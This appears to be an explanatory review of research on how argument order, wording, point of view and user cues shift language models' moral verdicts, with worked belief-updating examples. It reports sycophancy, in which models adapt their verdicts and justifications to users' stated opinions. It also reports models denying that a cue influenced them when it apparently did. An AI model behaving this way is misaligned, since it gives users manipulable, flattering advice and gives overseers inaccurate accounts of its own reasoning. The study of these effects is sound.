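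Late objections had a more consistent effect than late arguments in favour. Compared with the one-message version, moving the objection to a second message lowered every model's scores, by 0.20 to 0.33. Moving the argument in favour to a second message raised the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.28 and GPT-5.4 Pro by 0.21, but the rises for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.10) and Claude (0.02) were not significant. Claude's recency effect therefore comes almost entirely from late objections, so someone trying to manipulate it through the order of arguments could lower its scores more easily than raise them.

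Splitting the considerations over two messages can also change the verdict. Tennant and colleagues found that the single-turn and multi-turn versions produced different verdicts in 10 to 24% of cases. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on healthcare dilemmas and found a similar result. When the models had to choose between two patients or leave the choice to chance, 83% of answers favoured chance in the multi-turn format and 64% in the single-turn format. The paper concludes that its main findings aren't caused by the format, and random allocation was the most common choice in both, but the difference still amounts to about one answer in five.

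### Opinions, new facts and small talk

In the conversations where the user had an opinion, the researchers scripted the model's first reply as a question about what the user thought. The user then said they should, or should not, take the action. Compared with conversations without an opinion, this moved the average final score towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points in the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 2 to 6.5% of the scale's two-point range. None of the shifts in Claude was significant.

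This 6.5% cannot be compared directly with the 22% for order, because it is a distance along the scale and the 22% is a share of verdicts. The table gives both effects in the same unit. For the three models that showed sycophancy, reversing the order of two arguments in separate messages moved the scores about as much as replacing a user who opposed the action with one who favoured it.

The user's opinion could also enter the model's reasoning. In one version of the sweatshop case, the user told Gemini 3.1 Pro they thought they should buy the goods. The model first explained why that choice made sense and, after some small talk about the weather, advised buying the goods partly because the user already felt this was practical. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy, in which a model adapts both its verdict and its justification to the user's view. A judge model flagged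 more rationalising language when the user had stated an opinion, especially in the next reply. It also flagged some when the user had not stated one, so the measure also picks up a broader habit of reassuring people.

Small talk had almost no effect on the verdicts. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.20 points as negligible, and the largest average shift after an irrelevant remark was only 0.027 points. The limit is generous, since the average effects of sycophancy were all below it too, but 0.027 points would also fall below a much stricter limit.

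Relevant new facts had much larger effects. A separate copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these facts as constraints that argued against the tested model's earlier advice. In the sweatshop case, the new facts were that the user had ten minutes left and that the charity's main donor was boycotting the store. Across the everyday dilemmas, such facts moved average scores by up to 0.66 points. Claude's scores moved less, by up to 0.4 points, and on the AI-agent dilemmas they moved by only 0.15 when the new fact favoured the action.

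A model that ignored every new argument would have no order effect, so steadiness alone is a poor goal. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) makes this point about judges in court, arguing that a judge who never changes their mind and one who always agrees with the latest argument are both bad judges. The results for new facts show that the four models respond to reasons, but the order effect shows that the same reasons can count for more when they are given later.

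A model's response to a first message may also be a poor guide to how it responds to pressure later. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on questions about animal welfare. It scored them on recognising the moral issue in the first turn and on holding their position under pressure over several turns. Four models ranked differently on the two scores, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite falling from fifth to last. Since the scores measure different abilities, some models would probably have changed rank even if conversation length had no effect.

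### How much of the flipping is noise

Tennant and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word, and used one fixed random seed per model, citing cost as the reason for not using more. These settings reduce random variation, but the researchers acknowledge that commercial services can still return different answers to identical prompts. They did not rerun identical conversations, so the study has no measure of this variation to compare with its 13 to 22%. When Huang repeated identical yes-or-no prompts, GPT-5.6-Luna changed about 14% of its answers, which is within that range, although the model and the task were different.

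The conversations with both considerations in one message can partly substitute for reruns. Reversing the order in these single-turn conversations had almost no average effect, but individual verdicts still flipped. Some flips may be random. Others may be real order effects that cancel out, if the first consideration has more influence in some dilemmas and the second has more in others. Without reruns there is no way to tell these apart, but the flip rate puts a rough ceiling on the noise in single-turn conversations.

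Subtracting that rate from the multi-turn rate wouldn't isolate the order effect either. The multi-turn version contains an extra reply, and small random differences in that reply change the input for the next one. Longer conversations could therefore vary more even when the order of arguments stays the same.

The regression allows a rough estimate of how many flips recency can explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped in 22.3% of cases, and a shift of 0.44 in the log-odds can move a net total of at most about 11 verdicts in 100 across zero. Flips towards the later consideration can therefore outnumber the rest by no more than about 11, which means that no more than about 17 of the 22 went that way. At least a quarter of this model's flips must have another cause, possibly chance, a primacy effect in particular dilemmas, or errors by the judge on replies that scored close to zero.

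The average shift towards the later consideration is much better evidence of an order effect than the flip rate because the shift has a consistent direction, but its statistical certainty is somewhat inflated. For each order and user view, up to five of the 12,000 conversations per model begin in the same way and differ only in what the user adds later. The regression accounts for the model's overall view of each dilemma but otherwise treats these conversations as separate evidence.

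A smaller comparison in the paper's appendix uses only the replies given just before the new facts or remarks. On the AI-agent dilemmas, the recency effect was clear in Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.34), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.28) and GPT-5.4 Pro (1.08). On the everyday dilemmas, the effect for these models was smaller, at 0.67 to 0.79, and narrowly missed significance for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's figures of 0.41 and 0.44 were compatible with no effect. These numbers come from different regressions than those in the table, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the evidence for recency is weaker for Claude than for the other models.

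The conversations were also short and scripted, with at most five turns, only two initial considerations, and a user whose later messages were mostly the same regardless of the model's replies. A real user might answer the model's objections or drop an argument after a good reply. How order affects verdicts in such conversations is still an open question.

### The belief-adjustment model

Research on people has also found recency in step-by-step judgment. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) represents a belief as a number between 0 and 1, which each new piece of evidence moves up or down. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that people who give an estimate after each piece of evidence use their current belief as an anchor and adjust it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) add in *Information Sequence, Response Mode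 and Asset Valuation Judgment* that negative information lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, while positive information raises it less.

In a simple version of the model, S is the current belief and s is the strength of the next consideration, from −1 to +1. The new belief is:

S + (1 − S) × s, if the consideration is favourable (s > 0)

S + S × s, if it is unfavourable (s < 0)

The full model adds two constants for how sensitive a person is to each kind of evidence. The formulas above set both to 1. Suppose someone starts undecided, at 0.5, about whether Dana should drive her friend. The appointment counts for the drive with a strength of +0.6, and the promise counts against it at −0.6.

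| Order | After the first consideration | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The person ends up against the drive in the first order and for it in the second, although the considerations are equally strong. The promise lowers the belief more when it comes second because the appointment has already raised the belief to 0.80, so it has further to fall.

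If the favourable consideration has strength a and the unfavourable one has strength b, the final views from the two orders differ by a × b, whatever the person's starting view. In this example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With strengths of 0.2, it would be only 0.04. If both considerations point the same way, their order makes no difference. For example, starting from 0.5, favourable considerations of 0.6 and 0.2 lead to 0.84 in either order.

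Experiments on people broadly support these predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when the evidence was mixed, and the effect was larger when the pieces of evidence differed more in strength. It persisted despite training meant to help participants understand the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, by Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, found no significant order effect when all the evidence was positive or all of it was negative.

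The prediction changes when someone gives a single judgment at the end. If the person first combines considerations of +0.6 and −0.6, the two cancel out and the belief stays at 0.5 in either order. Hogarth and Einhorn also allowed for primacy when such tasks are short and simple, because the first piece of evidence can become the anchor. In complex tasks, they expected recency even with a single final judgment, since people may still process the evidence one piece at a time. When Tubbs and colleagues gave auditors mixed evidence, order mattered only for step-by-step judgments in one experiment, but also for a single final judgment in another.

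The models' behaviour fits the simplest version of this contrast. In the multi-turn conversations, the question "Should I?" comes with the first consideration, so the model tends to give a judgment before it has seen the second. In the single-turn version, the model sees both considerations before giving any judgment, and the average order effect disappears. This doesn't prove that models and people form judgments by a similar mechanism, especially as many models show the opposite bias to people in other experiments on the timing of questions.

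*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes a different mechanism that would also produce recency, in which people give too little weight to what they already believed when new evidence arrives. The biased reader of Dana's case made this mistake by giving the earlier consideration only 70% of its weight. Someone who misjudged the strength of new evidence but kept the full weight of their earlier belief would not show this order effect.

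The two mechanisms make different predictions when both considerations are on the same side. For example, two considerations in favour of an action might have weights of 1.0 and 0.2 in log-odds. If the earlier one keeps half its weight, the total is 0.7 (a probability of 67%) when the stronger consideration comes first and 1.1 (75%) when it comes last. The belief-adjustment model predicts no difference. Tennant and colleagues always paired one consideration for the action with one against it, so their results can't distinguish between the two mechanisms, but an experiment with two considerations on the same side could.

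### Possible causes in language models

Researchers do not yet know why models favour the later consideration. Tennant and colleagues mention one possible cause: transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) may be bad at "state tracking", which means keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes. In a moral conversation, the model would need to track the balance of reasons so far. If this is the cause, the earlier messages are still in the text that the model reads, but it fails to carry forward the conclusion they supported.

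*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support. The study compared models' answers to arithmetic problems before and after they received a piece of evidence that proposed an answer. Its formula is similar to the discounting calculation above. For a choice between two answers, it amounts to:

new log-odds = (1 + a) × old log-odds + effect of the evidence

If a is 0, the model's earlier preference keeps its full weight. In all nine models tested, 1 + a was between 0.20 and 0.65, so new evidence erased between about a third and four-fifths of the earlier margin. The earlier preference kept more of its weight when the evidence came from a user than when the same value came from a software tool. If moral preferences behaved the same way, later arguments would have more influence than earlier ones. That is a large assumption, though, because an arithmetic answer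 that a model worked out itself may not behave like a moral consideration that a user supplied.

A general weakness of transformers should also produce recency effects fairly consistently, but other experiments don't show that. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), researchers placed the same short piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list and filled the other positions with neutral text. Claude Opus 5 gave the evidence more weight in the later positions. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect, and Qwen3, an open-weight model, gave the evidence more weight in the first position with its reasoning mode on or off.

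Yet Qwen3 models seem to show the opposite bias on a different task. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models conflicting sources and found that they generally did better when the most up-to-date source came last in the prompt, and that some Qwen3 variants were particularly sensitive to the order. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

Some dependence on order seems common, whatever its direction. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model numerical data points one at a time and compared it with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function. The Gaussian process reached the same estimate whatever the order of the points, but the language model could reach different ones, so the data gave no reason for the difference. None of these three studies used moral questions, so they can't show which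 way a moral verdict will move.

Another possible cause is that models stick to what they have already said. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared fully specified requests with conversations in which the user revealed the same requirements bit by bit. Across 15 models and six types of task, performance was on average 39% lower in the conversations, and models that made a mistake tended not to recover. On its own, sticking to the first reply would lead a model to favour the first consideration, which is the opposite of what Tennant and colleagues found.

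Commitment could still produce recency if the model sticks to its latest reply. The model would respond to the second consideration with advice based mainly on it, then repeat that advice when the user asks "So what do I do?" Commitment to the first reply might explain some of the flips towards the earlier consideration. Researchers could test both ideas by replacing the model's intermediate replies with a neutral "I see" and checking whether the order effect shrinks.

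In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall in models' performance in such conversations to a gap between what the user intends and what the model takes the user to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. Their method for closing that gap reduced the losses across a range of models. Applied to moral advice, this suggests that a model may treat the user's first message as the whole problem, answer it with full confidence, and then read the second message as a correction.

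That reading is often reasonable. If Dana hears that she should keep her promise and replies that her friend will miss a hospital appointment, she may well be objecting to the advice. Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar inference in a conversation about whether to expose a holiday resort's unethical practices. The user kept adding obstacles, and Claude wrote that each round had "escalated constraints to justify inaction", treating the order of the conversation as evidence of what the user wanted. Some of the recency effect may therefore come from models interpreting the conversation as a person would, even though the researchers intended the order to be arbitrary.

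Sycophancy is a less charitable version of the same explanation. A user who adds an argument after hearing the advice seems to want different advice, and the model provides it. Tennant and colleagues raise the possibility that the order of considerations could signal the user's preference. If sycophancy were the main cause, though, the models that yield most to stated opinions should also show the most recency. But Claude's response to a stated opinion was close to zero (0.02), while its recency effect (0.39) was nearly as large as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.44). Claude may still be sycophantic when the pressure is only implied, but that would need separate evidence.

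Such evidence would have to distinguish giving in from changing one's mind for a good reason. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) first asks a model for its judgment, then has the user disagree without offering new evidence. A reversal after that is hard to explain as a response to reasons. In the conversations about Dana, the second message gives a new reason and may also hint at what she wants. An experimenter could separate the two by having her say at the start that she will give two considerations in random order and has no preference between the options. If the later consideration still had more influence, neither sycophancy nor a sensible reading of her intentions would be a good explanation.

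## Wording, point of view and emphasis

A writer can keep Dana's two considerations in the same order and still change how the case is told. The writer could say that she "lets her brother down" instead of "changes her plans", add "I'd drive the friend if I were her", or mention that the hospital appointment is for chemotherapy. Researchers often group these edits together as "framing" or "context". Any of them might change a model's verdict, but the change would be evidence of something different in each case.

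Swapping "changes her plans" for "lets her brother down" leaves the facts unchanged, so a change in verdict is a framing effect in the strict sense. The writer's opinion is a cue that adds nothing about Dana's situation but hints at whom to side with. A model that follows it may be sycophantic or may assume that the writer knows the people involved. The chemotherapy is a morally relevant fact, and a model that ignored it would give worse advice. The same flip rate could therefore be a sign of a serious flaw when only the wording changed and of good judgment when a new fact was added.

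### Rewriting everyday disputes

Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva tested both rewording and cues in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post, and four other models judged them. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that the post didn't give enough information. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

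Three of the versions made surface edits, which removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or inserted an irrelevant remark. Two more changed the point of view. One retold the story in the third person, about "the main person", and the other stayed in the first person but removed the forum's slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" On average, the surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts and the point-of-view versions changed 24.3%.

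| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

Each original post was run three times to measure how often the models' verdicts change without any edit. This noise floor averaged 8.3%, while surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. The paper concludes that surface edits have little effect beyond the models' usual inconsistency between runs, but that changes in point of view clearly have an effect.

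The two rates aren't quite comparable. A post counts towards the noise floor if any of its three runs differs from the others, but each altered version ran only once. If a model gives its less common verdict in 10% of runs, three runs will disagree 27% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.9), while a single new run will depart from the usual verdict only 10% of the time. A noise floor based on single runs would probably be a third to two-thirds of the published one, or about 3 to 6%, so surface edits may have a small real effect. The point-of-view rate is well above the noise floor either way.

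A bigger problem is that these versions changed more than the point of view. The models received the original posts with a prompt that named the Reddit forum and offered the forum's labels, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole", but received the rewritten posts with different prompts and neutral labels such as "At_Fault". Like the words "yes" and "no", such labels might change some verdicts on their own. These other differences seem to matter a lot, because the first-person version kept the narrator's point of view and still changed 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person version changed 27.3%, only six points more. The 24.3% therefore combines the effects of point of view, forum language and answer labels, and the effect of point of view alone could be much smaller.

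Even the claim that the facts stayed the same depends on judgment. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that every one kept the core conflict. But one reviewer flagged unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and their agreement figures imply that they flagged only one post in common.

### Which verdicts were fragile

To find out how settled each model was on a case, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original posts 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy of the verdicts:

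NE = −(1/ln 5) × Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k, and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. NE is 0 if all the runs agree and 1 if they spread evenly over the five verdicts. Ten runs for one verdict and five for another give an NE of about 0.40. At that level, the researchers estimated from fitted curves that the chance of a flip after an edit was 35 to 55%, depending on the model, compared with 15 to 25% at an NE of 0.05. They counted flips against a run left out of the entropy calculation, so the same random variation couldn't produce both the entropy and the flip rate.

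Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped most often, and verdicts against the other party least often. This ranking is more reliable than the exact rates, since the paper gives both 54.0% and 30.2% as the flip rate for posts where no one was at fault. Across all 11 versions, 58% of the flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

### Why self-justification backfired

The remaining six versions each added a cue. Three pointed towards blaming the narrator, for example "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", and three towards blaming the other party, for example "They've done this kind of thing before". Together the cues changed 10.8% of verdicts, which is not far above the noise floor, but many of the changes had a consistent direction. Reporting other people's disapproval raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

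Self-justification backfired. When the narrator said "I don't think I did anything wrong here", verdicts against the narrator rose by an average of 1.9 points. This effect was small, but it could change the verdict in a close case. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. When the self-justifying sentence replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong, three blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic".

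Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models judge credibility, treating self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. That would explain why the effect was contrary to what simple sycophancy predicts. But the instructions also told Gemini to remove or replace any remark that contradicted the added sentence, and in another post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Regret is at least weak evidence about a person's attitude, so its removal may explain some of the extra blame. Adding the self-justifying sentence without removing anything would separate the two explanations.

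The cues also differ in how much information they give the model. "They've done this kind of thing before" describes past behaviour and could be a good reason to blame the other party more. Other people's disapproval is hearsay, but it might reflect facts that the post leaves out. A flip after either cue isn't clearly a mistake.

### Changing the instructions

The researchers then changed the instructions on 100 unaltered posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts and lowered the share that blamed only one side from 71.0% to 67.2%. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts overall, with 39% changing for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

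The paper concludes that the instructions affect verdicts more than the wording of the story does, but the sample exaggerates that difference. The sample contained equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, so in half of them GPT-4.1 had originally blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts are the most likely to change. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, which is the verdict least likely to change. The 22.8% and the 24.3% therefore come from different mixtures of cases.

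When the models received only the post, with no instructions or labels, 55% of verdicts changed. Much of that figure could be scoring error, because another model sorted the free-text answers into the five verdicts. In a check on 59 answers, the scoring model agreed with one human rater 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%, while the two raters agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. It was much better at telling whether an answer blamed the narrator at all, so the fall in verdicts that blamed only the narrator, from 38.2% to 9.2%, is more convincing than the 55%. Without instructions to judge, the models mostly offered support and practical advice.

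Reasoning before answering made little difference to consistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of structured instructions on 69.2% of posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on V3, did so on 61.3% of posts, compared with 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but these two models differ in more than reasoning.

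The researchers also used a model to search the written reasoning for signs of checking, such as reconsidering a first impression. Posts that prompted such checks under all three sets of instructions received matching verdicts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for posts that prompted none. A difficult post would lead to both checking and unstable verdicts, so the checking probably doesn't cause the instability. In 58.3% of the reasoning texts, the model judging the post had taken a side within the first third of its analysis, and much of the rest may have defended that side.

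### Matching cues for both sides

Testing a cue in only one direction can't show whether the opposite cue would influence a model equally. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of every choice: without a cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the same cue towards option B. In the main task, the model chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups varied in size and in a trait such as age, wealth or nationality. The study also used BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices.

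They tried seven kinds of cue. Five were single sentences in the user's message, such as a personal preference, the result of a survey, or "It would make me really happy if you favored" one group. Another told the model to play a member of the group, and the last gave three earlier examples in which the answer was to save the smaller group. They tested these on DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, with and without reasoning.

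| Task | Average shift from a cue | Shift from rerunning the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

These are changes in how often a model chose an option over many trials, not flip rates. Random changes in both directions largely cancel out in such an average, so the noise is much lower than the 4 to 13% for single verdicts on the Reddit posts. The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a preference for the first option can't explain the shifts.

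In the most extreme example, DeepSeek without reasoning chose one answer to BBQ's questions about age 47% of the time. Adding a sentence about which group "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favor" changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on the group it named. The sentence gives no information about the people in the question, so it shouldn't affect a moral judgment about them. But it is close to an instruction, and a model that normally does what users ask may have treated it as one.

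Cues that pushed a model toward opposite choices often had unequal effects. To measure this, Blandfort and colleagues define steerability as the change in log-odds that a cue produces in its intended direction. Suppose that 50% of the time, a model recommends that Dana drive her friend. A cue favoring her friend raises this to 80%, but the matching cue favoring her brother lowers it only to 45%.

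- Towards the drive: ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 1.39
- Towards her brother: ln(0.55/0.45) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.20

The model's answers look impartial when nobody pushes for either side, but they shift much more easily towards people who favour the drive than towards people who oppose it. In the main task, 44.4% of the conditions that looked neutral without a cue had a statistically significant asymmetry of this kind, as did 39.3% in BBQ. After correcting for multiple tests, the figures were 43.0% and 28.6%. In DailyDilemmas, the uncorrected figure was only 8.8%, although "neutral" means less there because the two options represent different values.

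Asymmetry in how cues affect models can also be desirable. On BBQ questions that associated a bad trait with either rich or poor people, the models tended to choose the poor. Cues moved them away from this stereotype much more easily than they strengthened it.

### Cues that worked in reverse

Some cues pushed the models the opposite way. These reversals made up 17.7% of the significant effects in the main task and 10.5% in BBQ, but almost none in DailyDilemmas. Most of the difference between models came from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, for which about three-quarters of the significant effects in the main task and BBQ were reversed, while DeepSeek had almost no reversals.

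In a small pilot, GPT-5.2 had to choose which of two groups of patients to treat first after an accident. It chose patients arriving by private ambulance from a residential community 53% of the time and patients arriving on foot from a bus terminal 47% of the time. When the prompt said that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat the ambulance group first, the model chose that group only 12% of the time. When the prompt said that the chief preferred the bus terminal group, the model chose that group 81% of the time, so both cues shifted its choices toward the patients from the bus terminal.

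When the models wrote out their reasoning, reversals often came with remarks about fairness or discrimination. A model may interpret a cue favouring one social group as an attempt to make it discriminate, and then overcorrect. That is more defensible than following the cue, but the verdict still depends on a sentence that has nothing to do with who needs treatment.

After the models had chosen, the researchers also asked them whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78% of the trials sampled from significant reversals, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. In 92% of the few DeepSeek reversals, however, the model said the cue had pushed it the other way.

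Some of the denials may be true. Suppose a cue in favor of saving older people reduces the number of trials in which the model saves them from 50 to 30 in 100. The model now goes against the cue in 70 trials, but it might have made the same choice in 50 of them without the cue. If it denied any influence in all 70, at least 20 denials would be false, although nobody could tell which. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of what influenced it.

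In the main task, reasoning reduced the effect of personal preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65%, but more than tripled the effect of the three worked examples. The reasoning texts suggest that models treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. A few biased examples may therefore sway a reasoning model even when stating a preference does not.

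### Emphasis and new facts

The emotional appeals above concern the user's feelings. A writer can also emphasise the feelings of the people in the story, or add details about who they are and what will happen to them. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested such changes on 22 models, using 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule such as "Do not kill". They rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways:

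- The consequentialist version spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, for example "to prevent greater loss of life".
- The emotional version vividly describes the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, for example "terrified screams".
- The relational version replaces a stranger with someone close, such as a member of the decision-maker's family.

The relational version adds moral information, so a different verdict on it wouldn't be a framing effect. Many people think they owe more to their family than to strangers, and even someone who rejects that view would accept that replacing Dana's friend with her mother changes the facts.

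The consequentialist version is harder to classify. A clause about preventing loss of life mostly repeats a known fact if the dilemma already states that killing a gang leader is the only way to save the hostages, but it adds information if the original leaves the benefit vague. The emotional version comes closest to pure emphasis, because anyone would expect hostages to be afraid. But fear is also a harm, and screams suggest more of it than a reader might have assumed.

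Sauter and Schirmer measured the change in the probability that a model would choose to break the rule. They asked each question in three formats and both orders, repeating each ten times. For most models, the probability rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. It changed about as much for models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas as for models that often did. This result compares averages between models, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that answers flip most in close cases.

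All three versions add words in favour of breaking the rule. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test an equally long but irrelevant addition. They also didn't test one that strengthens the case for keeping the rule. The study therefore can't show how much of the shift is due to the content of the added words and how much any extra sentence on that side would cause. Irrelevant additions to the Reddit posts had a small effect, which suggests that content matters, but those were different models and cases.

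The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw only one version of a given dilemma. Their answers shifted in the same direction as the models', by 12.2 points for the relational version, 10.5 for the emotional and 8.3 for the consequentialist. But among the models, the consequentialist version had the largest average effect and the relational version the smallest. People seem to have responded more to who would benefit, and models more to an explicit statement of the benefit.

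How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor predictor of whether its judgments shifted as theirs did. OpenHermes 2.5, an older open model, matched people's original judgments on only 35% of the dilemmas, but its shifts on the emotional version correlated with theirs at 0.61. GPT-4o mini matched 65%, with a correlation of 0.50. These correlations are rough because they come from only 20 dilemmas. Still, a developer who tests a model only on fixed cases could easily miss how it responds when the details change.

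The human pattern is not necessarily the right target either. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need to stick to rules, while a personal assistant might need to give weight to relationships. They could make a small Llama model more or less sensitive to each kind of detail by adjusting its internal activity as it ran, but this lowered its scores on general tests by 1 to 3 points. Whoever chooses the setting would still need a view about which details ought to matter.

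### Reading a one-sided story

Responding to point of view could be either a fault or a sign of careful reading. When Dana tells her own story, she may leave out facts that favour her brother, so a reader has some reason for caution. A third-person account sounds as if it comes from an observer, who would have less reason to take sides.

In the Reddit experiment, Gemini wrote the third-person versions from the narrators' own posts, not from an observer's account, so they were as one-sided as the originals. The models could not have detected this, which makes their mistake understandable. A person could therefore rewrite a complaint in a neutral voice and gain some of the credibility of a witness without saying anything false.

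However, distrust of narrators doesn't explain the results very well. If the models had been discounting first-person accounts, hiding the narrator's authorship should have helped the narrator. Yet among the flips in the two point-of-view versions, 1,852 moved towards blaming the narrator and only 1,254 moved away. Models might instead judge the person they seem to be talking to more leniently, and a story about "the main person" removes the reason to do so. The new answer labels could also have contributed, so these counts can't establish the cause.

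A reader who doubts a one-sided story can also decline to judge it. The models could answer that they needed more information, but they withheld a verdict on only 0.2% of the unaltered posts when they explained first, and on 2.0% when the instructions were in the system prompt. Doubts about the narrator therefore seem to have rarely stopped the models from giving a verdict.

A better test would include a note in every version that one of the people involved wrote the original account and that an editor may have changed the pronouns. It would also use the same answer labels throughout. The choice between "I" and "the main person" would then carry no information about the source, so a model that still changed its verdict would show a framing effect in the strict sense.

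## Long reflection and discussion between models

The experiments so far asked for a verdict after one story or a couple of considerations. A model that reflects for longer, or discusses a case with other models, reaches many intermediate conclusions, and each one remains in the text it reads next. If it treats them as settled, an early difference in order can affect how it reads everything that follows. Considering the same arguments in a different order could then lead the model to different moral principles, which would be a strong form of path dependence.

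### How a conclusion becomes a premise

Suppose a model is choosing between two principles. On the flexible principle, a promise is one consideration to weigh against others. On the strict principle, a promise settles the matter except in an emergency. The model reads four equally strong arguments:

- Hospital (flexible): it can be right to break a promise to get someone to a hospital.
- Reliance (strict): Dana's brother turned down other helpers because he trusted her.
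- Purpose (flexible): promises matter because keeping them does people good.
- Reliability (strict): a promise that gives way whenever something better comes up is worth little.

After each argument, the model writes down which principle it favours, and this affects how it interprets the next argument. A model that favours the flexible principle can treat the brother's reliance as just another drawback to weigh, while one that favours the strict principle can treat the hospital trip as an emergency, which that principle allows anyway. Because the opposing argument loses some of its force in both cases, the table gives each argument a weight of 1 in log-odds, or 0.8 if it opposes the principle the model currently favours. Positive totals favour the flexible principle.

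| Step | Hospital first | Total | Reliance first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital, +1.0 | +1.0 | Reliance, −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | Reliance, −0.8 | +0.2 | Hospital, +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | Purpose, +1.0 | +1.2 | Reliability, −1.0 | −1.2 |
| 4 | Reliability, −0.8 | +0.4 | Purpose, +0.8 | −0.4 |

The four arguments cancel out at full weight, but the model ends up favoring the flexible principle on one route and the strict one on the other. The gap between the routes grows from 0.4 after two arguments to 0.8 after four. If equally strong arguments kept alternating, the gap would reach 4.0 after twenty, and the model would give the flexible principle a probability of 88% on one route and 12% on the other. The route is less likely to change the conclusion when one side's arguments are stronger. If the two arguments for the flexible principle had a weight of 1.5 each, the model would favor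 it on both routes, at +1.4 and +0.6.

A self-correcting process would revisit its earlier conclusions. If, after the fourth argument, the model set aside its running view and reweighed all four from scratch, both routes would give a total of zero.

Forgetting also limits the influence of the route. Suppose the running total loses 30% of its size at each step and new arguments always count in full. If two models with different initial views read the same arguments, the difference between them shrinks to 24% of its original size after four arguments and to 3% after ten. The recency effect that models show over two turns would therefore make the last few arguments decisive and the early ones almost irrelevant, rather than build up over a long discussion. An early difference can grow only if the model holds on to its conclusions or interprets new arguments in light of them.

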